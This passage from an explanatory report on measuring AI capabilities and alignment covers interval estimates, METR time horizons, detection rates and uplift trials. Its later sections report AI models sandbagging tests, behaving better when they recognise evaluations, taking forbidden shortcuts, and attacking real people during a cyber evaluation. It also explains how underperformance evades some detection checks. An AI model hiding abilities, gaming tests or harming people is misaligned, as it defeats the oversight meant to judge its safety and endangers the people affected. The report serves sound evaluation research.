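- *Extrapolation.* *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) starts from the probability that each prompt in a sample produces the unwanted behaviour. The method looks at the highest of these probabilities and projects how high they will go as the number of prompts grows. Its forecasts held up for up to a thousand times as many prompts as the sample contained.
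- *Generating examples.* *PosteriorBench* (2026) compares methods for producing realistic examples of a rare behaviour on demand. No earlier training method beat a simple baseline, which samples from the model until the behaviour turns up and then trains the model further on those examples. The baseline still has to find its first examples the slow way.
- *Searching for failures.* Red teaming, in which people or programs hunt for inputs that make a model misbehave, can uncover a failure that random sampling would miss. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) separates this from work that estimates how often a failure occurs across a population of inputs.

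Extrapolation is the closest substitute for the missing trials, but it assumes that the most dangerous prompts follow the same pattern as the sampled ones. A small sample can't rule out an unusual kind of prompt that works far better than the rest. For a threshold of one in 10,000, a tester who extrapolates from fewer than 30,000 trials should report the result as a forecast.

### Why the real interval is wider

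All of these calculations treat the trials as independent, and most real tests break that assumption.

Related tasks are one reason. Suppose the forty programs come in ten groups of four, and the programs in each group share one type of flaw. A model that can exploit one program in a group can probably exploit the others, so the forty tasks provide less information than forty unrelated ones. The effective number of tasks is n / (1 + (m − 1) × r), where n is the actual number, m is the group size and r is the correlation between results in the same group. If r is 0.5, the effective number is only 16, and the interval around 7.5% widens to about 1.5% to 30%.

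The UK AI Security Institute published a framework called HiBayES in 2025 for tests with this kind of structure. It uses a hierarchical Bayesian model, which estimates a success rate for each group of tasks and an overall rate at the same time. When a group has little data, its estimate also draws on results from the other groups, so one lucky success in a group of four doesn't produce an estimate of 25% for that type of flaw. The institute designed the framework to work even with fewer than 20 data points per evaluation. The estimates depend partly on assumptions about how similar the groups are, so the tester should publish those assumptions with the result.

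Repeated attempts can mislead even more. If the developer gives the model ten attempts at each of its forty tasks, and the model solves the same three tasks every time and none of the others, it has 30 successes in 400 attempts. Treating those attempts as independent gives an interval of 5.3% to 10.5%, which is too narrow. The extra attempts show almost nothing new about how the model would do on other tasks, so the right interval is still 2.6% to 19.9%.

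Real results do cluster like this. METR, a research nonprofit that tests AI agents, ran an agent based on GPT-5 on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the agent solved about a third of the tasks every time, failed about a third every time, and had mixed results on the rest. When the statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, they therefore treated attempts at the same task as correlated, even after allowing for the task's difficulty and the AI's ability.

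Some tests are too small for any method to help much. The software package in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items. OpenAI's Cyber Range has exactly 15 scenarios, of which GPT-5.3-Codex passed 12. If we treat those scenarios as a sample of a wider set of networks, the 95% interval for the pass rate runs from about 55% to 93%. The invented 75% cut-off in specification A lies well inside that interval, so the verdict changes from "above" to "unresolved".

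Small tests can work better for judging whether one model is stronger than another. The package favours paired comparisons, in which both models take the same tasks, because differences in task difficulty then cancel out. For the company that wanted to call its new model "similarly safe" under the EU Code, two separate sets of 200 tasks gave an interval from 12 points worse to 8 points better. If both models had taken the same 200 tasks and their results had differed on only 36, the interval would have run from about 8 points worse to 4 points better.

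Running many tests raises the chance that at least one interval misses the true value. With twenty independent 95% intervals, that chance is 64%. A cautious fix is to use 99.75% intervals, which limit it to 5%. For a result of three tasks out of forty, the 99.75% interval runs from 1.6% to 29%.

How errors on individual tests affect the final decision depends on how the developer combines the tests. If exceeding any one cut-off triggers the safeguards, each added test raises the chance of a false positive. OpenAI required GPT-5.3-Codex to meet all three of its cyber cut-offs before it would consider the model possibly High, and under that rule adding tests makes a false negative more likely. If each test has an 80% chance of detecting a model that really is High, and the three are independent, all of them will detect it only 51% of the time.

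### One success or reliable success

The number of trials also depends on which success rate matters. An attacker who can retry in private needs one success, while an attacker whose first failed attempt alerts the defenders needs the model to work nearly every time.

The average success rate per attempt isn't enough to answer either question. A model with a 7.5% chance of success on every attempt at every task has a 54% chance of solving a given task at least once in ten attempts. A model that always solves the same three tasks out of forty and never solves the others has the same average rate, but it still solves only 7.5% of the tasks after ten attempts. A tester concerned about attackers who keep trying therefore has to run all ten attempts on each task and count the tasks solved at least once.

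Reliability can fall just as sharply. An attack with twenty steps, each with a 95% chance of success, will succeed only 36% of the time. A single benchmark score can hide this. Suppose a model answers 98% of a set of easy questions correctly on one try each. If its errors are random, it will answer a given question correctly ten times in a row only 82% of the time. If it always gets the same 2% wrong, it will answer the rest correctly however often the tester repeats them.

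For misuse by a patient attacker, the model's best performance matters more than its consistency. Consistency matters more when people rely on a model to behave well, such as by refusing dangerous requests.

High reliability is as hard to establish as a very low success rate, because both require ruling out rare outcomes. By the rule of three, a tester needs about 300 successes in a row to show with 95% confidence that a model succeeds at least 99% of the time. A few broken tasks would make that impossible, however good the model was.

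### A real interval: METR's time horizons

METR's best-known measurement puts a model's ability into units of human time. Software engineers attempt each task against the clock, typically about four per task, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. (For 29% of the tasks it has no valid timings and uses an expert's value instead.) An AI agent then attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve in which the chance of success falls as the human time t gets longer:

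chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

At t = h the chance is one half, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. β sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. GPT-4's horizon is about 4 minutes, so it succeeds about half the time on software tasks that take a person 4 minutes. The horizon measures a task's difficulty by how long a person takes, so a model with a 12-hour horizon doesn't necessarily work for 12 hours.

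METR's intervals account for related tasks and repeated attempts. METR draws a random sample of its roughly 80 families of tasks, then of tasks within those families, then of attempts at those tasks, and fits the curve again. It repeats this many times, and the spread of the results gives the interval. METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks in January and re-estimated 14 models, and the new estimates generally fell within the old intervals.

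Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reported an estimated horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. If a safety framework required extra safeguards for any model with a horizon of at least 40 hours, a full working week, the estimate would be well below the threshold, but the interval would contain it. The interval also contains 8 hours, so the test can't show whether the model was above or below a threshold of one working day.

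### When the tasks run out

The interval is so wide mainly because Opus 4.6 solved most of METR's tasks. To find the task length at which success drops to 50%, a tester needs both shorter and longer tasks. None of METR's roughly 230 tasks was longer than 30 hours, and few were close to that, so the upper end of the interval was more than twice the length of the longest task. *How to game the METR plot* makes a similar criticism, counting only 14 tasks in the range that mattered most for the estimate. One or two extra successes there could raise a model's horizon considerably.

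In March, METR (2026) examined how much the estimate depends on reasonable choices in the analysis:

- Without the tasks that are publicly available, the horizon of Opus 4.6 falls from 12 hours to just over 7. Most of the difference comes from a handful of research-engineering tasks. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks.
- If METR pretends that the model solved every task shorter than 15 minutes, which would be a better record than its real one, the horizon falls from 12 hours to 9. Without those odd failures on easy tasks, the best-fitting curve is steeper and crosses 50% sooner.
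- METR's guess is that correcting for errors in the human times would lower the horizons of leading models by about 30%, though it couldn't rule out anything from 0% to 60%.

A later reanalysis of the human times points in the opposite direction. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reports that horizons rose by 28–47% after accounting for people who had tried a task and failed. Anyone who sets a threshold in hours has to decide how to treat those failed attempts, since the decision could move a model across the threshold.

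In the same reanalysis, the doubling time of time horizons changed by less than 10% under every variation, so the trend is much better supported than any one model's level. The trend is more useful for a risk characterization, which can report that abilities are growing fast, than for a determination, which depends on the level.

The same proportional increase in task length can also reflect very different gains in ability. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AIs, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. A 10-minute threshold would have separated models that hardly differed in ability.

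Running out of hard tasks mostly makes it difficult to show that a model is below a threshold. Opus 4.6 was clearly above a threshold of 4 hours, because the whole interval lies above that, but METR couldn't show that it was below a high threshold. In May, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. A company that wants to show that its next model is below a threshold therefore needs to have harder tasks ready before the model is finished.

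Such tasks are expensive because each needs about four human attempts, so timing a single 40-hour task takes about 160 hours of expert work. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, in November. It added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one of these, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. Here too, how much that result rules out depends on how many designs the staff read.

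### A threshold of two inside an interval of 1.3 to 3

Anthropic has already had to deal with an estimate that straddles one of its own thresholds. Its safety framework has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which the company meets if it observes or expects its AI capabilities to advance at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and if the speed-up plausibly comes from AI automating that research.

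METR investigated with unusual access to Anthropic's internal data. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's main estimate as progress at roughly twice the rate between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval from about 1.3 to 3 times. Under the three-way rule, this result is unresolved.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, nevertheless concluded from the report and the framework that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic had said that week that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the investigation or see the unredacted report. The central estimate supports Cotra's reading, as do the words "or expect", since progress that is still speeding up may be expected to pass the threshold soon. But the interval includes speed-ups well short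 of twofold, and METR's comparison period may not match the baseline in Anthropic's definition.

Running 360 more programs would narrow the interval for the hacking test, but more trials can't narrow this one, because there is only one Anthropic and one recent year to observe. Most of the remaining uncertainty is about how to interpret the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the investigators found most informative, and that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible readings. Outsiders therefore can't check whether the interval should be narrower.

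### What no interval covers

A confidence interval covers only the error from testing a sample of tasks, not the error from weak elicitation or from tasks that may be a poor proxy for the dangerous ability.

Errors from a poor proxy can be much larger than the sampling error. METR's intervals often extend by a factor of two in each direction. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared METR-style horizons with OpenAI's and Google's figures for real work inside those companies. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. The comparison is rough, because Naam inferred the benchmark figures from a general index of AI capability and the companies' work differs from METR's tasks. But even a much smaller gap would be wider than METR's intervals.

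Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found a similar mismatch when it gave six models real tasks from its own work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the models, including the two that lead Epoch's capability index, met the standard the group expects of employees.

In both comparisons, the benchmark made models look more capable than they were at real work. A proxy can also understate a model's ability, for instance if the forty small programs leave out the type of flaw that the model is best at exploiting. The developer should therefore publish the interval with the conditions it depends on: "3 of 40 tasks solved; 95% Wilson interval 2.6% to 19.9%; one attempt per task, one hour, a basic debugger; unresolved against a threshold of 15%."

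## Make sure that a negative result means something

Even if a longer test put the whole interval below 15%, the developer still wouldn't know whether the model could do better with a different prompt or more time.

A popular slogan holds that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. It is a useful warning against treating a failed search as proof, but taken literally it is wrong. If a test would very probably have revealed a capability, failing to find it is good evidence that the model lacks it. The strength of that evidence depends on the detection rate, the probability that a test reveals a capability when the model has it. (Statisticians call this sensitivity.)

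### What a pass is worth

Suppose a committee thinks there is a 30% chance that a model has a dangerous capability, and its test has no false positives. A model that passes either lacks the capability or has it and slipped through. If p is the committee's estimate before the test and d is the detection rate, Bayes' rule gives the probability that a model has the capability even though it passed:

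p × (1 − d) / (p × (1 − d) + (1 − p))

With a detection rate of 60%, this is 0.12 / 0.82, or 14.6%. With a detection rate of 95%, it is 0.015 / 0.715, or 2.1%. Both results are passes, but the probability is about seven times as high with the weaker test.

| Detection rate | Estimate before the test: 10% | 30% | 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 30% | 70% |
| 30% | 7.2% | 23.1% | 62.0% |
| 60% | 4.3% | 14.6% | 48.3% |
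| 80% | 2.2% | 7.9% | 31.8% |
| 95% | 0.6% | 2.1% | 10.4% |

The slogan is literally true only in the top row, where the test can't detect anything.

For a committee that considers a miss 50 times as bad as a needless safeguard, the cut-off was about 2%. If the committee starts from a probability of 30%, the test needs a detection rate of just over 95% before a pass lets the committee skip the safeguards. If it starts from 70%, the test needs a detection rate of about 99%.

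False positives matter much less. If the test also flagged 10% of the models that lack the capability, the 14.6% would rise only to 16%. Repeating the test can help a lot, but only if the second run could detect a capability that the first one missed. Two independent negative results at a 60% detection rate lower the probability to 6.4%. If both runs used the same bad prompt, the probability may stay at 14.6%.

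Developers rarely report a detection rate. For example, the summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 says the company sees "no indication" that the model "can develop novel offensive capabilities" in cybersecurity. To estimate how likely the model is to have such capabilities, a reader would need to know how often Anthropic's tests would find them in a model that had them.

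*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) takes the stricter view that tests can establish a lower bound on what a model can do but never an upper bound. That is right if a bound has to be certain, but a committee only needs the capability to be improbable enough, and a negative result on a test with a high, measured detection rate can show that.

Testers also need to be clear about what "having" a capability means. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, argue that treating a score as evidence of capability already assumes a theory of what capability is. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, offer a simple one. A model exhibits a capability if it performs well on representative examples of a task. It possesses the capability if it would do so given some "reasonable" prompt, meaning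 one that doesn't supply the ability itself. Asking a model to translate like a professional is reasonable, but giving it a French–English dictionary is not. Thresholds are usually about whether a model possesses a capability, which a test doesn't measure directly because it measures only what the model exhibits.

### How tests miss capabilities

A weak prompt can make a test much less likely to detect a capable model. Suppose a model's true success rate is 20%, and the developer applies the safeguards if the model solves at least six of the forty tasks. With good prompts, the test detects this model 84% of the time. If a weak prompt halves the model's success rate to 10%, the detection rate drops to 21%.

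Suppose the committee initially thought there was a 30% chance that the true rate was 20% and a 70% chance that it was 5%. A pass with good prompts lowers the 30% to about 7%, but a pass with the clumsy prompt lowers it only to about 25%, so the committee learns very little from it.

It can be hard to guess which prompts are bad. Greenblatt and colleagues cite an earlier finding that some models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated.

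Too little computing time has a similar effect, as with the Google DeepMind score that rose sharply once the company allowed several attempts. A tester can check for this by running some of the tasks with longer time limits. Suppose the model solves three tasks in one hour, five in three hours and seven in nine hours. Each tripling of the time adds two tasks, so there is no reason to think the improvement stops at nine hours, and an attacker could easily run the model for 27. If the model instead solves the same three tasks at every time limit, the low score is much more convincing.

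Software faults can reduce the detection rate to zero. The AI Security Institute once misconfigured a cyber evaluation, making it impossible to solve. The model tried so persistently to cheat that it set off a security alert. A less persistent model would have failed without setting off an alert, and its score would have looked like any other failure. Partial faults are probably more common. If ten of the forty programs are broken, the detection rate for the model with a true rate of 20% falls from 84% to 57%. It takes little effort to prevent this by having someone solve every task before the run, in the same environment that the model will use.

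A score that counts refusals as inability can understate what a model can do. If the model had refused twenty of the forty tasks and solved three of the others, its score would still be 7.5%, but it would have solved 15% of the tasks it attempted, with an interval from about 5% to 36%. Using 15% as an estimate for all forty tasks assumes that the refused tasks were no easier or harder than the rest. It is better to test a version of the model that doesn't refuse. Anthropic used a "helpful-only" variant with reduced safety training when it tested how well Opus 5.5 could plan and run a simulated covert influence operation.

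Refusals can also distort tests of what a model tends to do. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) examined whether four models would sabotage safety research when acting as assistants in an AI lab. Some of the models often refused the work. A model that won't do the research can't sabotage it, so a count of zero sabotage attempts reveals little about that model.

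Finally, a correct result can go out of date as debuggers, prompts and the software for running agents improve. A safety margin allows for some improvement, but a detection rate applies only to a particular date and set of tools, so a test that worked well in January may be poor at finding what attackers can do by December.

### Experiments that hide an ability on purpose

To measure a method's detection rate, researchers need models that definitely have the capability, so that they can count how often the method finds it. They know of only a few natural examples, so they make their own.

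Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to perform like much weaker ones unless the prompt contained a password. They then tried to recover each model's full ability without the password and compared the results with its performance when given the password. The tasks included writing code, solving mathematics problems, explaining errors in code and answering questions from MMLU, a large multiple-choice test.

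Fine-tuning, which means further training on a chosen set of examples, worked well. For tasks with long answers, a single high-quality demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations were not much better than four. MMLU needed a few hundred, perhaps because a model learns much less from a one-letter answer than from a full solution. On explaining errors in code, models fine-tuned on good demonstrations still performed much worse than they did with the password.

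When the demonstrations were often wrong, no number of them restored full performance. This is a serious limit for frontier models, because a model may be able to do something that no available expert can demonstrate. When the researchers had only poor demonstrations but could recognise a good answer, simple reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful attempts) still recovered most of the ability in many cases. The forty-program test suits this method because a script can check whether the model has found the secret string.

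*The Elicitation Game*, a 2025 experiment by Hofstätter and colleagues, added "circuit-broken" models, another kind of model with a hidden ability, and later researchers have reused its models and prompts. One successor comes from Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*. (Sandbagging is the usual name for deliberate underperformance in a test.) They studied attention heads, the components that move information between different parts of a text, in four open models:

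1. They gave each model the same 400 MMLU questions twice, once with instructions to answer correctly and once with an incentive to answer wrongly.
2. They linked heads whose activity varied together across the questions, and sorted the heads into groups.
3. They compared the two conditions. Under the incentive to answer wrongly, heads had fewer links within their own groups, in all four models and with all four methods of grouping.
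4. They switched off the heads that had lost the most links and measured the model's accuracy again.

In all sixteen combinations of model and grouping method, switching off these heads recovered more of the suppressed performance than switching off random sets of heads did on average. It lowered accuracy in the honest condition by at most 1.25 percentage points. The amount recovered varied between models.

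This method takes few resources, which makes it attractive as an extra check, but it requires access to the model's internals. It also relies on a comparison between honest and sandbagging conditions that the researchers created themselves. A tester who used it on a new model would have to assume that the same heads change when a model underperforms spontaneously as when it is asked to underperform.

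### When a model recognises the test

A model can also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported in December that several properties that make models easy to oversee were weakening. In one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

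An alignment evaluation tests what a model tends to do, for example whether it deceives its users, while a capability evaluation tests what it can do. The 96% figure means that the testers had almost no runs in which the model showed no such suspicion, so they couldn't easily compare its behavior with and without it. The figure doesn't show that the suspicion changed the model's behavior.

*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic looked for signs of test awareness inside the model and checked whether they were connected to a concrete choice. The company found such a connection in 43% of the transcripts from its automated behaviour audit of Mythos 5.2, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. Anthropic acknowledges that this awareness affects its confidence in the model's safety. The post criticises the company for not estimating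 how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction, because without an estimate readers can't tell how far to adjust their own confidence.

The effect can be large. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a test of two Anthropic models in an environment that tempted them to take a forbidden shortcut. Adding one line to the prompt that described the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating from 34% to 7%, but the earlier Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The post calls the findings very tentative, and they come from a single environment and a couple of days' work.

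If these figures hold up, a clean record would be much weaker evidence of how a model behaves in ordinary use when the model recognises the test. Ten runs would have a 98% chance of catching, at least once, a model that cheats 34% of the time. If the model cheats only 7% of the time when it recognises a test, that chance would fall to 52%.

In the AI Security Institute's tests, neither Claude Mythos Preview nor Claude Opus 4.7 spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research, and both refused to help with it substantially less often than earlier models. But all the models tested could reliably tell the scenarios from real use when prompted to, and the institute wrote that it could not rule out that this affected their behavior. It therefore considered the result insufficient to conclude that the models would never undermine such research in practice.

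Two well-informed testers can interpret the same improvement differently. Mythos 5 had attacked real people during one of the institute's cyber evaluations in July, and newer models behaved better in later testing. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the institute and Anthropic disagree on whether better training or awareness of being tested explains the improvement.

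A model that recognises a test may behave better than usual, which weakens good behaviour as evidence but has much less effect on bad behaviour. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that the model often reasoned, with invalid justifications, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the setting as a simulation.

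Test awareness matters for a capability test only if the model then performs below its ability. CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), a law firm's summary of the AI Security Institute's December 2025 trends report, reports that models could sometimes underperform when prompted to, but that there was not yet evidence that they tried to do so spontaneously. That finding is now a year old. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists among its limitations that test awareness may be more common than the company believes.

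Even a modest suspicion of sandbagging weakens a pass. In the earlier example, a pass on a test with a 95% detection rate and a 30% starting estimate left a 2.1% chance that the model had the capability. If a model with the capability had a 5% chance of successfully hiding it, the detection rate would fall to about 90% (0.95 × 0.95), and the remaining probability would roughly double to 4%. If the chance of hiding were 20%, the remaining probability would be 9%. In either case, a committee with a 2% cut-off would have to apply the safeguards without direct evidence that the model had hidden anything.

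### Catching deliberate underperformance

A tester can ask a model whether it sandbagged, but a confession is weak evidence unless the tester knows how often that kind of model confesses to things it hasn't done. *Did you lie?* (2026) put eleven yes-or-no questions about sandbagging to several models. Llama-3.3-70B, an ordinary open model, falsely confessed on three of them, and the smaller Llama-3.1-8B did so on six. Three other ordinary models answered all eleven correctly.

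Another approach is to look for scores below what guessing would produce. On questions with five options, a model that guesses at random will get about 20% right. If it gets 5% right over many questions, it is probably recognising the correct answers and avoiding them. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) tried this check on models with 7–9 billion parameters that had been instructed to underperform, and the check failed to flag them. The models had changed which option letters they favoured rather than avoiding the correct answers. One model's share of E answers rose by 21 percentage points, which a check of the letters would have caught. Larger models may behave differently.

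A more sophisticated check comes from educational testing, where examiners look for implausible patterns, such as a student who misses easy questions but answers hard ones. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) applied this idea to HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, with a threshold set to wrongly flag 10% of ordinary models. The check flagged 28 of 31 runs (90%) in which models underperformed on targeted items. It flagged only 11 of 31 (35%) when models underperformed uniformly across the benchmark, because their results looked much more like an ordinary model's.

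The value of an all-clear therefore depends on the kind of sandbagging the tester suspects. If the tester starts out thinking there is a 10% chance of targeted underperformance, an all-clear reduces that to about 1%, but the same starting suspicion of uniform underperformance falls only to about 7%. Uniform underperformance is especially worrying when the threshold is based on the total score, because it can lower the total below the threshold without producing many odd-looking results.

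Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, gave human investigators a harder test. A "red team" prepared five models. Two underperformed on some evaluations unless they received a password, and the other three were harmless, though two of them had odd habits such as overusing double negatives. A "blue team" had 160 person-hours to investigate the models without knowing which were which. It read transcripts, tried many prompts, and used probes, which are simple classifiers that check a model's internal activity for signs of deception.

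The blue team classified one model out of five correctly. It flagged all three harmless models and one of the two sandbaggers. It cleared the other sandbagger, Cedar, writing that "we are confident that the only model that should be deployed is Cedar".

Some harmless models were mistaken for sandbaggers. One was a copy of a small, weak model with extra layers that did nothing except make it look bigger. The team expected more from a model of that size and put the chance that it was sandbagging at 95%, though the rules of the game probably encouraged exaggerated confidence. An automated transcript reader flagged another partly because its accuracy was almost exactly 50%. Prompting was especially misleading, since seemingly irrelevant prompts sometimes improved harmless models as much as they improved sandbaggers.

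The blue team then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. Fine-tuning Cedar on a single correct demonstration raised its scores sharply, and the team correctly identified it as a sandbagger. The team also cleared one harmless model, but it became less suspicious of the second sandbagger, Oak. It classified two of the five models correctly. The team had run out of time to train Oak on the one evaluation where Oak underperformed. Later analysis showed that this training would have raised Oak's score by about 35 percentage points, probably enough to expose it.

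The blue team caught one of the two sandbaggers in each phase. With only two cases per phase, the 95% interval for the detection rate runs from about 9% to 91%, so Taylor and colleagues are right not to estimate the rate. Real sandbagging might also be easier or harder to find than in this test. A model that reasons openly about its strategy could reveal it, while one that underperforms in pursuit of its own goals might resist training better than a password-locked model.

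### Raising the detection rate

A test detects a capability only if the tasks work, the model attempts them, the testers bring out its ability, and the score isn't low by chance. The overall detection rate is roughly the product of the probabilities of these four conditions. The table shows a model with a true success rate of 20%. The figures in the last row before the total follow from the number of tasks, and the others are invented.

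| What has to go right | Before | After | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tasks and software work | 95% | 99% | Solve every task in the test environment first |
| The model attempts the tasks | 90% | 98% | Test a version that doesn't refuse |
| The testers bring out its full ability | 85% | 95% | Fine-tune on demonstrations; allow more time |
| Luck doesn't push the score below 15% | 84% | 96% | Use 160 tasks instead of 40 |
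| **Overall detection rate** | **61%** | **88%** | |

None of these initial probabilities looks alarming, but together they give a test that misses about two in five dangerous models. No single remedy helps very much. Using 160 tasks alone raises the detection rate only to 70%. With all four remedies and a starting estimate of 30%, the probability that a passing model has the capability falls from 14% to about 5%, which is still above the committee's 2% cut-off.

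Fine-tuning on correct demonstrations of the same task is the best-supported way to bring out a hidden ability. In the auditing game, a single demonstration restored the full performance of both sandbagging models, including Oak in the later analysis. Training the models to stop refusing recovered none of the lost performance, and training on a different task worked for Cedar, which underperformed broadly, but not for Oak.

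A developer can measure this part of the detection rate by hiding a harmless ability in copies of its own model, giving those copies to the test team without identifying them, and counting how often the team recovers the ability. If the team succeeds in 19 out of 20 cases, the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate runs from about 76% to 99%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is at least 95%, the team would need 59 successes in a row, which is a lot of work. The measurement would still be useful, though abilities that developers hide deliberately may be easier to recover than ones that are hidden for other reasons.

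The AI Security Institute does something similar for a monitor that looks for cheating in its evaluations. It ran the monitor on examples of cheating that staff had identified by hand and estimated how many the monitor missed. Because the monitor can miss cases, the institute asks readers to treat its counts of cheating as lower bounds.

Sometimes the tasks are too easy to support a negative result. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to get a quick upper bound on the model's abilities. The model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier evaluations, and METR reported that the tasks could not provide a bound. METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, because the results fitted the existing trend and Anthropic had shared a little supporting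 evidence.

METR (2026) wrote that "we are uncertain, but think it's unlikely" that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research and development. It based its observations on access to the model and some information from Anthropic, which could also review and edit the summary. Readers can reasonably give such a judgement some weight, but its reliability depends partly on what the developer chose to share, and extra trials wouldn't reveal anything it left out.

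### Can testers try too hard?

Developers sometimes object that all this effort measures the testers' skill more than the danger. A test team may have a version of the model without safeguards, permission to train it, expert demonstrations and a large computing budget, while a typical criminal has only a subscription and a few hours. If the threshold is about what criminals could do, a score that depends on the team's advantages will be too high.

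The auditing game offers some support for this. Training raised Oak's score by about 35 percentage points, but the password raised it by only 13, so the training apparently did more than uncover what Oak had been hiding. Training also raised some harmless models' scores on ordinary tests by about 10 points. One demonstration raised most models' tic-tac-toe scores to nearly 100%, because the opponent always played the same way and a model could win by repeating the moves it had seen.

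The best reply is that testers only need to be better at elicitation than the attackers they are worried about. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* makes this a condition for drawing any conclusions about misuse, and the EU Code similarly requires matching the relevant attackers. Those attackers may be more capable than the typical criminal. A well-funded group can spend months on one target, and the public can invent far more prompts than a test team will try in 20 business days. If someone steals a model's weights, or its developer publishes them, attackers can fine-tune it too.

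If the model stays below the threshold even with expert demonstrations, generous time limits and no refusals, the developer has a much stronger case that ordinary attackers would fail too. The objection that the elicitation was excessive applies only to a result above the threshold. In that case, the developer can rerun the test under the conditions a realistic attacker would face and publish both scores, so that readers can debate which attacker matters.

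Testers may have to stop short of what attackers can do, for safety. Before the July incident, the AI Security Institute had given agents internet access to mirror the tools an attacker would have, and in a small number of runs the agents used it to act against real people. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and then tightened its controls on internet access. If these controls, which real attackers don't face, keep a model from using something that would have helped it, its score will be too low, and the institute will need other evidence to judge by how much.

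## Run trials with people when quick tests stop discriminating

A test with a high detection rate reassures people only when a model does badly on it. In biology, the leading models now do well on most tests that a developer can run quickly, so these tests rarely provide that reassurance.

### Tests that almost every model passes

Developers used to rely on written biology questions to rule out danger. If a model knew less than a virologist about fixing a failed experiment, it probably couldn't coach a beginner through one. According to METR (2026), that argument weakened in early 2025, when OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties.

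In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) described biology as a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly and easily, so it could no longer make a strong argument that the risk was low. It couldn't make a strong argument that the risk was high either, because a model that can answer questions about laboratory work may not be able to help a beginner do that work.

A pass is the worrying outcome, but it is weak evidence of danger if harmless models pass too. Suppose a model that could substantially help a beginner would pass a written test 99% of the time, and a model that couldn't would pass 90% of the time. If a committee initially thought there was a 30% chance that the model could help, a pass would raise that estimate only to 32%. A failure would lower it to about 4%, but leading models rarely fail.

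Harder questions would bring the scores down again for a while. They still wouldn't show whether a person can use the answers.

### How an uplift trial works

An uplift trial measures how much a model helps people perform a task. Researchers recruit people who resemble the actor described in the threshold, such as students with some science education and no laboratory experience. They randomly assign some participants to use the internet alone and the rest to use both the internet and the model. Everyone attempts the same task, and graders score the results without knowing who had the model. Because assignment is random, any difference between the groups comes from the model or from chance.

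Researchers can report the effect as a ratio or as a difference. If 5% of the comparison group and 10% of the assisted group succeed, the uplift is twofold, or 5 percentage points. If the rates are 40% and 80%, the uplift is still twofold, but the difference is 40 points. The difference is more useful for estimating how many extra people could do something dangerous. The comparison group's success rate also limits how large the ratio can be. If 25% of that group succeed, the uplift can be at most fourfold.

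The word "uplift" can also confuse readers because organisations use it differently. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), some use it for any gain in human performance, the UK's institute uses it for help to bad actors, and OpenAI has used it for gains between model versions. The guidelines also list ways a trial can go wrong. People in the comparison group may secretly use AI, which shrinks the measured effect, or a company may update the model halfway through.

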